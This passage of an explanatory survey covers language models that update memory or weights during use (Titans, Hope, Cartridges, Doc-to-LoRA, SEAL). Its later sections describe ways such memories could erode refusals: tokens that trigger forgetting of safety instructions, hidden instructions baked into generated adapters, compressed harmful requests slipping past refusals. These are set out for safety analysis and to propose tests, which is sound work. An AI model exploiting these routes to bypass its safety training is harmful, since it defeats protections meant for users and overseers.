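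In the rebuilt version, the memory helped on every task, though the whole model didn't always beat simpler ones. The MAC model correctly filled in 5.51% of masked words in news articles, compared with 5.23% without the neural memory and 5.58% for an ordinary transformer. On film recommendations, the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the right film in the list) from 0.34 to 0.44, while an established recommendation model scored 0.45. The memory-only version forecast the temperature of electrical transformers slightly better than two standard methods, but its error was 0.487, higher than the 0.420 in the original paper.

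Di Nepi and colleagues blame the losses mainly on cutting the text into pieces, often only 32 tokens long. Their sequences had at most 512 tokens, so these experiments are a fair test of the components but not of the long-context claims.

They also froze the rest of the model and continued to train only the neural memory on its key-value loss. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes and then slowly declined. They suspect that the frozen matrices, which produce the keys and values, no longer suited the changing memory. This is discouraging for hopes that such a memory will build up skills from one text to the next, but it matters less for remembering the beginning of a document while reading the end.

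Retrieving facts seems to be harder than storing them. In a very small test, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) trained a MAC model on 10, 25 or 50 facts until its training loss showed that it had stored them all. The model then produced 0% to 40% of them in free-form answers, and chose the right answer from a list 45% to 85% of the time. The paper promotes a competing way to store facts, and a model this small may not be representative.

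In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) put a Titans memory into an agent that receives ten instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order. When each instruction came with a number, and the same number appeared again when it was due, the agent made no mistakes. When it got only a single signal to begin, it lost about 5.7 of ten points, where random guessing would lose nine. This is probably because a query can retrieve only what the memory stored under a similar key, and without the numbers the agent had little to match. The memory could bridge gaps 20 times as long as the attention window, but Waide and Lieck think forgetting is probably its biggest limitation.

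### Adding a memory to a finished model

A frozen model can use a neural memory if the memory has been suitably trained. In *Titan-Llama*, Pan and Behrouz (2026) restricted attention in the first four layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to blocks of 512 tokens and added neural memories to those layers to stand in for the older text. The memories and their gates have 17 million trainable parameters, about 1% of the total. Pan and Behrouz trained these parameters on a billion tokens of web text and then on long-context questions, without changing Llama's own weights.

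The table compares the result with the original model and with the same blocks without a memory. Scores are percentages. The first row is a reading test on long articles and stories, and the second is a reading test on fictional patient records.

| Test | Blocks, no memory | Blocks with memory | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 23.9 | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| LongHealth | 14.5 | 40.8 | 54.3 |
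| One hidden item, 32,000 tokens | 0.0 | 78.7 | 99.3 |
| Several questions, 32,000 tokens | 0.0 | 34.5 | 83.5 |

These gains may overstate how much the memories store. The later layers still had full attention and could look up old text directly, so the added parts may only have repaired the signal those layers needed. When Pan and Behrouz restricted attention in the later layers too, the memory raised the QuALITY score by 8 points instead of 17. The decline at 32,000 tokens follows from training on sequences of at most 16,000.

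### ATLAS and the case for calling it memorization

ATLAS, also from Google, revises the update rule itself. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, object that Titans fits its memory to one token at a time, even though a single token often means little without its neighbours. Their Omega rule fits the last $c$ tokens together:

$$\ell_t(W) = \sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t} \gamma_i \, \lVert M(\phi(k_i); W) - v_i \rVert^2$$

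$M$ is the memory network, and the weight $\gamma_i$ determines how much token $i$ counts, so the memory can skip filler words. With $c = 1$, the rule reduces to the single-token rule.

The function $\phi$ increases the memory's capacity by adding products of the key's entries. A key of 64 numbers has 2,080 different products of two entries, so a matrix applied to these products can separate far more keys. The products also reduce interference. Two keys of length one that overlap by 0.6, like those in the TTT example, overlap by only $0.6^2 = 0.36$ once the products are suitably scaled. ATLAS replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the accumulated gradient so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. On BABILong with 10 million tokens, ATLAS reports "+80% accuracy" and an improvement over Titans.

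Behrouz and colleagues call this "test time memorization" rather than "test-time training". The memory stores and retrieves information within one context, while the model's other parameters and the memory's starting weights keep their pretrained values. Once the memory is cleared, the model typically retains nothing from that context to use in the next. *Nested Learning* takes the same view and counts these methods as a form of in-context learning.

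The distinction is useful because other descriptions of the technology can sound more drastic. In *Titans + MIRAS*, a post on Google's research blog, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) write that models work by "updating their core memory while it's actively running". Titans and ATLAS do change parameters through gradient steps during use, so they count as test-time training in the broad sense. But their updates last for only one context if the software clears the memory.

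### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* proposes a middle ground between a memory that lasts for one context and weights that never change. Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new lasting ones. In a transformer, attention responds to every token, while the MLPs stop changing when training ends. Their continuum memory system would fill the gap with a chain of MLPs that update at different frequencies.

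Each MLP in the chain collects gradients for a set number of tokens, $C$, and then takes one step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{last } C \text{ tokens}} \eta_t \, \nabla L(\theta; x_t)$$

Each MLP's weights are updated every $C$ tokens and stay fixed between updates. If three MLPs have $C$ set to 512, 2,048 and 8,192, a text of 8,192 tokens updates them 16 times, four times and once, respectively. The most frequently updated MLP adapts and forgets quickly, while the least frequently updated one changes little and may still contain what the first has lost. In a language model, $L$ is the next-token loss, as in TTT-E2E, rather than the key-value loss used in Titans.

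How long an update lasts depends on the version. In the fully nested version, a fast MLP returns to its starting weights at the end of its context. The next slower level learns those starting weights, so one context can influence the next. The basic formula has no reset, so a provider could let the slowest MLP keep learning across documents or users.

Hope, the architecture built on this idea, combines such a chain with a modified Titans memory. Titans uses fixed matrices to produce the keys, values and gate settings, while Hope produces them with small memories that also change as the model reads. Only the queries still come from a fixed matrix. Hope therefore learns part of its own update rule from the text it reads.

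The best evidence for the slower levels comes from an experiment in which the team gave pretrained Llama models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and tested their translations into English. When an ordinary model was given both languages in its context, one after the other, its translations became almost as poor as they were with no material at all. A version with three extra levels of MLPs nearly matched the ordinary model's results with one language at a time. Two languages are a small sample, but the design should prevent this kind of forgetting.

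Trained from scratch with 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. But when it had to find one of many keys in 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 14.8%, better than Titans but far below the transformer's 61.4%.

Behrouz and Mirrokni call Hope a proof of concept in *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025). Google has not published Hope's code or weights, according to *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million parameters. Google also does not seem to have confirmed publicly that any released model uses Titans, ATLAS or Hope.

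### What the memory could do to a refusal

If a developer gave a finished Titans model ordinary safety training, most of the resulting dispositions would be in weights that stay fixed during use, including those of the attention layers, the ordinary MLPs and the persistent tokens. Only the neural memory's weights change, and a reset restores their starting values. The memory's loss rewards returning the right value for a key and does not directly favour answering harmful requests.

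The memory can still change the model's behavior because, like text in the context, it changes the signal that later layers receive. The size of this effect probably depends on the design. In MAC, the retrieved vectors are additional input to attention, which can give them little or no weight. In MAL, all of attention's input has already passed through the memory, though connections around each layer preserve some of the original signal.

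Antonelli and colleagues found that harmful examples in the context mostly left refusals intact, while gradient steps on the same examples did not. Neither result settles how a neural memory would behave, because it takes gradient steps on the text and its output enters the network much as context does. If it really acts like context, the first result is fairly good news.

If an operator saves the memory and loads it into a new conversation, the harmful text could still affect the model. Unlike with context, the provider may no longer have that text to scan.

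Forgetting could also remove safety instructions. In a long conversation with a Titans model, instructions in the system prompt eventually leave the attention window, and after that only the neural memory retains them. An attacker could look for words that raise the forgetting gate $\alpha$. Ten tokens with $\alpha$ at 0.5 would reduce everything stored before them to about a thousandth of its strength. The refusals in the slow weights would survive such an attack. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found a related weakness in Mamba-type models, where short phrases can irreversibly overwrite information in the hidden state.

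Hope is riskier, because its MLPs train on next-token loss. Behrouz and colleagues also suggest initializing those MLPs from a pretrained model's. If that model has had safety training, training on the text it reads during use would change matrices that help produce its refusals, as in TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT. A slow MLP that never resets could then carry the damage into later conversations.

### The missing experiment

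No published study appears to have measured refusals in Titans, ATLAS or Hope. Titan-Llama would be a good place to start, because its frozen base is an instruction-tuned model that was available for testing before anyone added a memory.

The experiment could place a long text before each of several hundred harmful requests. Some texts would be harmless stories, some would show an assistant complying with harmful requests, and some would begin with safety instructions followed by thousands of tokens of filler. Every text would need to be much longer than 512 tokens, since the memory doesn't update until it has read a full block. The team would sample ten answers per request and report both the harmful compliance rate and the share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers complied.

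The comparisons would need some care:

| Model | What the model reads | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Text and request | The effect of ordinary context |
| Titan-Llama, updates off | Text and request | The effect of adding and training the memory |
| Titan-Llama, updates on | Text and request | The additional effect of the updates |
| Titan-Llama, memory saved after the text | Request only | The effect of the memory alone |

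The second row is necessary because training the added parts on web text and reading questions could weaken refusals before any update takes place. The last row matters most because it loads the saved memory into an empty conversation, which rules out the text itself as the cause of a change in refusals. In the standard version of Titan-Llama, the later layers can still access the whole text through full attention, so a change seen with the text present might have nothing to do with the memory.

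The team would also need to ask harmless questions, because a model that produces nonsense could appear safe. They would need to check that the memory can recall the text, or they could mistake a memory that stored nothing for a harmless one. For Hope, they would have to continue the same test over many conversations without resetting the slowest MLP, and repeat the harmful requests after each conversation.

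## Memories written into parameters that last between sessions

A Titans memory normally resets to its starting values at the end of a context. A company that wants its model to know a product manual for months could paste the manual into every conversation, but the model would have to process it each time. Or it could train the model on the manual once and keep the changed parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning does this but risks catastrophic forgetting, so several teams have tried to confine new knowledge to parameters that are largely separate from the rest of the model.

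### A few slots in a large table

Lin and colleagues at Meta replaced one MLP in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer computes four queries, finds the 32 keys that best match each query, and averages their values, with more weight on the closer matches. The keys and values are trained parameters, so they remain when the text is gone, unlike the keys and values in attention.

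Each token reads at most 128 of the million slots, so a new fact could go into slots that few other texts use. Some of the slots that a text reads probably serve general purposes such as grammar, however, and overwriting them would affect everything else. Sparse memory finetuning therefore ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that finds words typical of one document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n(i) + 1}$$

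Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch of text reads slot $i$. $B$ is a set of 1,000 background batches of ordinary web text, and $n(i)$ is the number of those batches that also read slot $i$. Suppose 40 of the new batch's 10,000 reads are from slot P and 10 are from slot Q. If 900 background batches also read P and only three read Q, P scores 0.0004 and Q scores 0.0055. The gradient step changes only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots.

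Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each as a batch of paraphrases. For one fact, updating 25 slots was enough for the model to name the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*. The sparse method learned the facts at least as well as full fine-tuning or LoRA. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11% with the sparse method, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. Part of this advantage came from a simpler optimiser that suited the sparse method, but the sparse method also caused less forgetting when all three used the same optimiser.

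A smaller experiment gave less favourable results. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an already trained Qwen model with half a billion parameters, then trained it on medical exam questions. The first two score columns show percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Parameters updated per step | Medical exam | General trivia | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
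|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 1.4 million | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 9 million | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 494 million | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot almost nothing, but it gained only about half as much as LoRA on the exam. The sparse updates may not be the only reason for the low forgetting, because the new layers first went through a round of general training that the other methods didn't get.

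In this version, the memory layers sit beside the original MLPs. When Gupta and colleagues replaced three MLPs instead, the model lost five to eight points on general trivia. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2026) also replaced MLPs, and needed a "healing" stage on general instruction data to make the model coherent again. In a model with safety training, the discarded MLPs may have helped produce refusals, so replacing them could weaken refusals before the memory has stored any new facts, though neither team measured this.

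### A document as a trained cache

For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the key-value cache, which stores attention's keys and values for the context, takes 84 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a much smaller cache for each document, called a cartridge, and load it in place of the full cache. A cartridge might have 2,048 positions, each with a key and a value in every layer. Gradient steps change only these vectors and leave the model's weights fixed.

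Eyuboglu and colleagues generate the training data for a cartridge by a method they call self-study. The more obvious method, minimising next-token loss on the document itself, produced a model that could recite the document almost perfectly but answered other kinds of question about it badly. In self-study on a company's annual report, for example, the model reads a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens and a general instruction, such as to ask a question or request a summary. It writes a message about the passage, and a second copy of the model, which has also read the passage, replies. The instructions are the same for every document, so nobody has to write questions about this particular company.

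Training then compares the model's predictions on the conversation with the passage in its context and with only the cartridge loaded. If $\tilde{c}$ is the passage, $s$ the conversation and $Z$ the cartridge, the objective is

$$\min_Z \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, s_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_Z(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\big)$$

This is called context distillation. SDPO also uses one model as both teacher and student, but with error messages instead of the passage.

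On average across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of putting the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. They can also cover documents too long for the model's context window. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 128,000-token window learned to translate Kalamang from a cartridge trained on a 484,000-token textbook, and it translated better than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context. Training a cartridge of that quality takes about half an hour on eight H100 chips, so the method makes sense only for documents used in many requests. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends it to large collections of documents.

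A loaded cartridge also affects answers that have nothing to do with its document. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues at Apple measured this in *Cartridges++* (2026) by pairing cartridges with unrelated questions. The model's general knowledge and instruction following both got worse, and the cartridges disrupted the model more than the full documents did. In some answers, the model invented quotations from the document or claimed that it answered a question on a different subject. The model also often answered questions about the document as though it contained evidence that it didn't.

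Laguna and colleagues attribute the problem to the self-study data, which include no unrelated questions. Attention can give very little weight to irrelevant text in an ordinary cache, but nothing in the training objective limits a cartridge's effect on unrelated questions. Making just 1% of the training data general-purpose examples helped substantially. A router that unloads the cartridge for unrelated questions brought accuracy close to that of the model without it. The router chose correctly for more than 90% of both related and unrelated questions.

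### Adapters from a single reading

Half an hour of training is too long for a document that a user has just uploaded. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another, can produce an update without any gradient steps when the document arrives. *Generative Adapter* (2024) applies this to a stream of text. A frozen language model reads each chunk, and a generator turns the model's internal states for all the chunks so far into a new adapter.

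Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train their hypernetwork by context distillation over a corpus of about three million passages. If $H$ is the hypernetwork, $c$ a document, $x$ a question and $y$ the model's answer with the document in context, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c) \,\big\|\, p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training updates only the hypernetwork $H$. Each new document then needs one pass through the frozen language model and $H$, which outputs a rank-8 LoRA adapter for one matrix in every MLP. All gradient-based learning happens in the outer loop, so the method falls outside the narrow definition of test-time training, but it still changes the model's effective weights.

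On long documents from one benchmark, Doc-to-LoRA generated an adapter in about 0.2 seconds, while ordinary context distillation on 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes. The adapter retained 86% of the score that the model got with the text in its context, and the slower method retained 75%. On two other sets of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA retained only about half of that score. Newer generators mainly change how the document is fed into the hypernetwork. According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), SHINE appends learned memory tokens to the text and reads their states in every layer, while the paper's own system, CLIK, generates the adapters for all layers jointly.

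In *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, Derehag (2026) tested the released version as a memory for facts about users. Derehag's company, MidBrain, makes a text-based memory system, though the paper considers replacing part of it with adapters. With one document, the model scored 0.755 on factual questions using the adapter and 0.882 with the text in context. When the adapter failed on questions that the model could answer from the text, 46% of the wrong answers were correct for other questions about the same passage. The adapter had evidently stored much of the content but not which fact answered which question.

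### Size, removal and combination

The largest of the three mechanisms is more than 200 times the size of the smallest. The figures below use the published settings, with one 2,048-position cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one adapter for Gemma 2 2B.

| | Sparse memory | Cartridge | Doc-to-LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers changed or added | About 0.5 million per step | About 134 million | About 2.4 million per chunk |
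| Removal | Restore a saved copy of the old values | Stop loading it | Stop loading it |
| Combination | All facts share one table | Load several in a row | Add them together |

A memory's size is a poor guide to its side effects. Eyuboglu and colleagues stored the same document once as a cache (a cartridge) and once as a LoRA adapter, and tested both on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. As they increased the size to about one gigabyte, accuracy with the adapter fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while accuracy with the cache fell only to 54.3%. Laguna and colleagues' results suggest that this test understates the harm cartridges do, but the comparison still favours the cache.

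Removing one fact from a sparse memory is harder than it appears from the table. A provider can save the old values before each step, but later facts may use the same slots, and restoring the old values would damage those later facts. Restoring the memory to its state before all the updates is safe. A cartridge or adapter made from a single document doesn't have this problem.

Cartridges also seem easier to combine. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a separate cartridge on the annual report of each of four companies, then loaded the cartridges in pairs. The model could answer questions that needed both reports, and it did better than with one cartridge or with as much of the text as fit in its context.

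Doc-to-LoRA adds the adapters to the same matrix, so every one of them affects every request:

$$h = Wx + \sum_d B_d A_d x$$

Using several adapters at once is useful when each covers a different chunk of one document. With unrelated documents, the wrong adapters interfere with the right one. In one of Derehag's experiments, the first eight layers of Gemma received the adapters for all the documents, and the later layers received only the relevant one. The score fell from 0.611 with eight documents to 0.111 with sixteen.

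Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that the adapters a hypernetwork generates for different documents point in much more similar directions than fine-tuned adapters, which are nearly perpendicular to each other. This similarity may be why generated adapters interfere with each other so much. They instead merged the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents, then generated a single adapter from the result. This consistently worked better than merging the weights of finished adapters, though one adapter of fixed rank still has to hold the information from all the documents.

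### Refusals with the memory attached

A provider can unload a cartridge or generated adapter to restore the tested model, or load it only for users who need the document it encodes. Sparse memory offers less protection because its table is part of the model, so an update affects every later user unless the provider keeps separate copies.

None of this protects the answers the model gives while the memory is attached. Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked ordinary reading-comprehension questions without the passages. The model scored 0.096, less than half of the 0.201 it scored with the same sentence in its context. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the stored text. If an adapter made from a harmless sentence can worsen factual answers, it could plausibly affect refusals too.

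Nobody appears to have published a refusal test for sparse memory finetuning, cartridges or Doc-to-LoRA adapters made from documents. The closest evidence comes from Laguna and colleagues, and it covers two other behaviors that developers train into models: following instructions and admitting that evidence is missing. Two studies of related methods measured safety.

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, used encoders that turn text into a short series of vectors. They compressed harmful requests this way, so the models received only the vectors. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of the requests as plain text and 37% after compression. The rate fell from 63% to 11% for a Mistral model, but only from 97% to 86% for Llama 2. The encoders had learned to preserve the content of a text, but in the two models whose internals they examined, the compressed requests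 no longer activated the signal that normally leads to a refusal. Adding a correction to the vectors restored most of the refusals, which suggests that the ability to refuse was intact.

With a cartridge, the user's request remains ordinary text, so the model may refuse harmful requests much more reliably. The risk is greater if the stored document contains the harmful content and the user only asks the model to carry out the document's third step. The model would then have to recognise the harm from trained vectors, much as in Nguyen and Lin's experiment.

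Generated adapters can also make a model safer. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained a hypernetwork to turn written safety policies into an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The adapter raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 80.0% to 97.6%, compared with 93.6% when the policies were in the context. Leaving out the policy for one kind of harm generally lowered safety for that kind. They trained the hypernetwork on safety data, so an adapter generated from a product manual would probably affect safety much less. Still, the result shows that a generated adapter can greatly change how often a model refuses, presumably in either direction.

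An attacker might therefore hide instructions in a document that a company later turns into an adapter. Tests by Charakorn and colleagues suggest this could work. The researchers left the passage in the context and put the question into the adapter instead. Although the hypernetwork had trained only on storing information, the adapter it produced also carried the request. The model's answers contained 59% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 19% for the base model without the passage. A page with a hidden instruction could influence the model in every session that loads the adapter, even though no suspicious text appears in the context.

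Sparse memory has a different weakness, which comes from its background corpus. If safety training has adjusted the table, some slots may help the model refuse. Ordinary web text contains few refusals, so those slots could look almost unused and rank high for overwriting whenever the model reads them while processing new text. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the background corpus would help, but the formula is based on how many batches read a slot, not how much the slot matters. A slot that 50 of the 1,000 background batches read still gets 43% of the highest possible weight.

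Most deployed agents keep their memories outside the weights, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), partly because it is hard to inspect stored parameters or delete information from them. Generated adapters partly avoid this problem because, as *vSFT* (2026) notes, a provider can store and edit the memory as text and generate the adapter only when a request needs it. The provider can then scan the text for instructions, or delete a fact such as a user's birthday and generate a new adapter in under a second. Text that passes the scan may still produce a harmful adapter, so the provider would still have to test the model's refusals with the adapter attached.

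## Models that write their own fine-tuning data

In self-study, the method behind cartridges, people choose the instructions for the practice conversations, and the model never learns which kinds of conversation work best. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that adds this learning step. The model writes its own training data, called a self-edit, which can include settings such as the learning rate. Researchers test whether training on the self-edit helped, then train the model to write more of the kind that did.

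### One self-edit, step by step

Suppose the text is a short passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry. The model reads the passage with an instruction to list its implications. The list, which is the self-edit, might include that people crossed the river by ferry before 1932 and that the bridge made the ferry unnecessary. A copy of the model then trains on the passage and the list for ten passes with ordinary next-token loss, updating only a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The copy then answers questions about the bridge without seeing the passage.

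This is the inner loop. If $C$ is the passage, $\tau$ the set of questions and $\theta$ the model's weights, then

$$\text{SE} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C), \qquad \theta' = \text{train}(\theta, \text{SE}), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better than } \theta \text{ on } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The outer loop makes rewarded self-edits more probable. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO, the algorithm used in TTRL, and the related algorithm PPO, but training was unstable. They settled on ReST-EM, in which the model writes several self-edits, the program discards those that earned no reward, and the model fine-tunes on the rest. When the reward is 0 or 1, this approximates the gradient used in TTRL's reinforcement learning, because self-edits that earned 0 contribute nothing to it. The match is only approximate because the step treats the reward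 as fixed, although it depends on the model's weights before the self-edit is applied. A list of facts that helped an earlier version of the model may add nothing to the current one, so each round uses new self-edits, written and tested with the latest weights.

The experiment on facts ran for two rounds, each using 50 passages with five self-edits per passage. The team tested every self-edit three times with different random seeds and kept only the best one for each passage. They discarded the trained copy of the model after each test, so only the model's skill at writing self-edits carried over.

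### Facts recalled without the passage

The passages came from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions about them. The model was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on 200 new passages with 974 questions, first training a separate copy for each passage and then one copy on all 200 together. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

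| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, a problem that also arose in the development of cartridges. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is 0.7 points, or about seven questions, which is too small to mean much. Its lead of 4.4 points on 200 passages is more convincing. After training on only 100 successful examples, a 7-billion-parameter model could write training data that worked as well as a far larger model's.

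Much of the improvement was available more cheaply, however. Zweiger and colleagues also tried other instructions for writing the self-edit:

| Instruction | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
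| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage or write a longer list worked better than two rounds of reinforcement learning on the standard instruction. In at least one example, reinforcement learning had mainly made the self-edit longer and more detailed. Still, reinforcement learning improved results for every instruction, by 2.5 to 11.4 points.

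### Settings for ARC puzzles

In the second experiment, the self-edit was a set of training settings rather than text to learn from. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct read the demonstrations of an ARC puzzle and chose which of four groups of augmentations to use, the learning rate, the number of passes, and whether the loss should cover all tokens or only the output grids. The training tools came from Akyürek and colleagues.

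Without any weight update, the model never solved the puzzle. It succeeded 20% of the time with self-edits generated before reinforcement learning, and 72.5% of the time after one round of ReST-EM.

These percentages come from eight test puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues chose these and the 11 training puzzles because the small model could solve them with well-chosen training settings. The model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, so 20% is eight successes in 40 attempts and 72.5% is 29. Each puzzle accounts for 12.5 percentage points. Hand-tuned settings solved all eight. Since one set of settings works for every puzzle, the model may only have learned a good default, and the experiment doesn't show that it can tailor the training to a puzzle. The result is a proof of concept and gives little evidence of how SEAL would do on ARC as a whole.

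### One edit after another

A model that learns from everything it reads would have to keep its edits. Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for a short series of passages to the same model and retested it on the earlier passages after each edit. Accuracy gradually declined but didn't collapse. They had not trained the model to retain what it had learned, and suggested a reward that penalises forgetting.

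Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, built such a reward and ran a much longer test, with 100 SQuAD passages in a row. In their method, SCoL, a frozen SEAL-trained model has already written the implications. The model being updated decides where to store them, by naming up to ten of its 28 layers to receive a LoRA update. The reward for a choice is

$$r = \text{accuracy on the new passage} - \lambda \cdot \text{average drop on earlier passages}$$

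With $\lambda = 1$, an update that reaches 60% on the new passage but lowers accuracy on the earlier ones by 20 points scores 0.40. An update that reaches 50% with a five-point drop scores 0.45, so the outer loop ranks it higher. All the methods in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Each passage, just after its update | Earlier passages, after all 100 updates |
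|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Always update the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| SCoL without the penalty | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Under SEAL's procedure, the model forgot almost everything, including answers it had known before the first update. SCoL retained more but still ended below the model that had never trained on the passages. Most of its improvement in retention seems to come from leaving the earlier layers unchanged, because a fixed rule of updating only the last ten layers did nearly as well. Wang and colleagues also trained one adapter on all 100 passages together, and it scored 26.5%, slightly below the untouched model. The collapse therefore came mostly from storing the passages one after another.

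### Half a minute per edit, and a test for every text

SEAL scores each self-edit by fine-tuning a model on it and then testing the model with questions, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A reward model like the one used for InstructGPT needs only a single pass through a network. One round on 50 passages requires 750 of SEAL's fine-tuning runs and takes about six hours on two H100 chips. Most of the computation is in the outer loop, where the model learns to write self-edits. After that, a new passage needs only one self-edit and one training run.

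The outer loop also needs a test for every text. SQuAD supplies questions with its passages, and ARC puzzles have known answers, but a company's emails or a new research paper come with neither. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while the text is still in its context. If it misread the text, though, it would presumably be rewarded for learning the mistake, as happens in majority voting when the majority is wrong.

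One version of SCoL scores updates without using questions. It rewards an update for making the new text more probable and penalises it for making earlier texts less probable. In a test on 40 long documents, the updated model answered 42.3% of questions correctly without the document in its context, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole document in context. The difference is small for so few documents, but it suggests that the outer loop can work without reference answers.

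### When the model designs the template

In SEAL, people write the instruction and the model follows it to create training data. Since the choice of instruction mattered so much, an obvious next step is to let the model write the instruction too. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write its own templates, each with an instruction for creating training data and the settings for training on it. The model worked from its weights alone in one variant, while in the other it was also given an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. The archive started with four templates written by people.

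Neither variant beat the best human-written template, an instruction to rewrite the passage, which scored 50.3% on the 200 test passages before any reinforcement learning. Without the archive, the model began asking for metaphors and paradoxes, such as comparing a concept to a gear in a machine, and scored between 26% and 29% throughout. With the archive, it started at 4.4% because it had chosen a learning rate high enough to ruin the updated copy. Its score rose to 45.1% after two rounds, then fell to 36.5% after four.

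The best templates in the archive variant asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, roughly combining the two best human templates the model had been shown. By the fourth round, the five templates in each batch were near copies of one another. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the filtered imitation, because a template that does slightly better than the rest dominates the next round of training examples and the model stops trying anything else. They suggest rewarding novelty.

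Repeated training also made the human template worse. Accuracy with the rewriting instruction fell from 50.3% to 40.7% over four rounds, even though the loop selected self-edits for raising accuracy. In the original SEAL experiment, two rounds had raised it from 49.4% to 55.6%. Cheong and colleagues' setup differed in several ways, including leaving the original passage out of the training data, starting from a model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and using a different grader. The rewrites also became shorter with each round. One possible reason for the drop in accuracy is that short rewrites contain fewer errors and so earn more rewards, until they leave out facts that the questions ask about.

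Later systems apply the same idea to agents, which produce long records of their own actions. *CLaaS* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter on a deployed agent's attempts and loads it back into the running server. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent during a task on the text of that task so far. This helps while the text contains something new, but when the agent gets stuck and repeats itself, it trains on its repetitions and drifts further. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to phrases that appeared in earlier updates. This raised success rates by up to 5.0 points on simulated household tasks and 4.9 on software repairs, at up to 1.9 times the running cost.

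### What the reward leaves out

SEAL's reward depends only on the test $\tau$. Suppose two self-edits about the bridge both raise the model's score from two out of five to four out of five. The model still refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests after the first edit, but only 80 after the second. Both edits earn a reward of 1. If the second had led to five correct answers, it would have been the best of its group, and the outer loop would have trained the model to write more self-edits like it.

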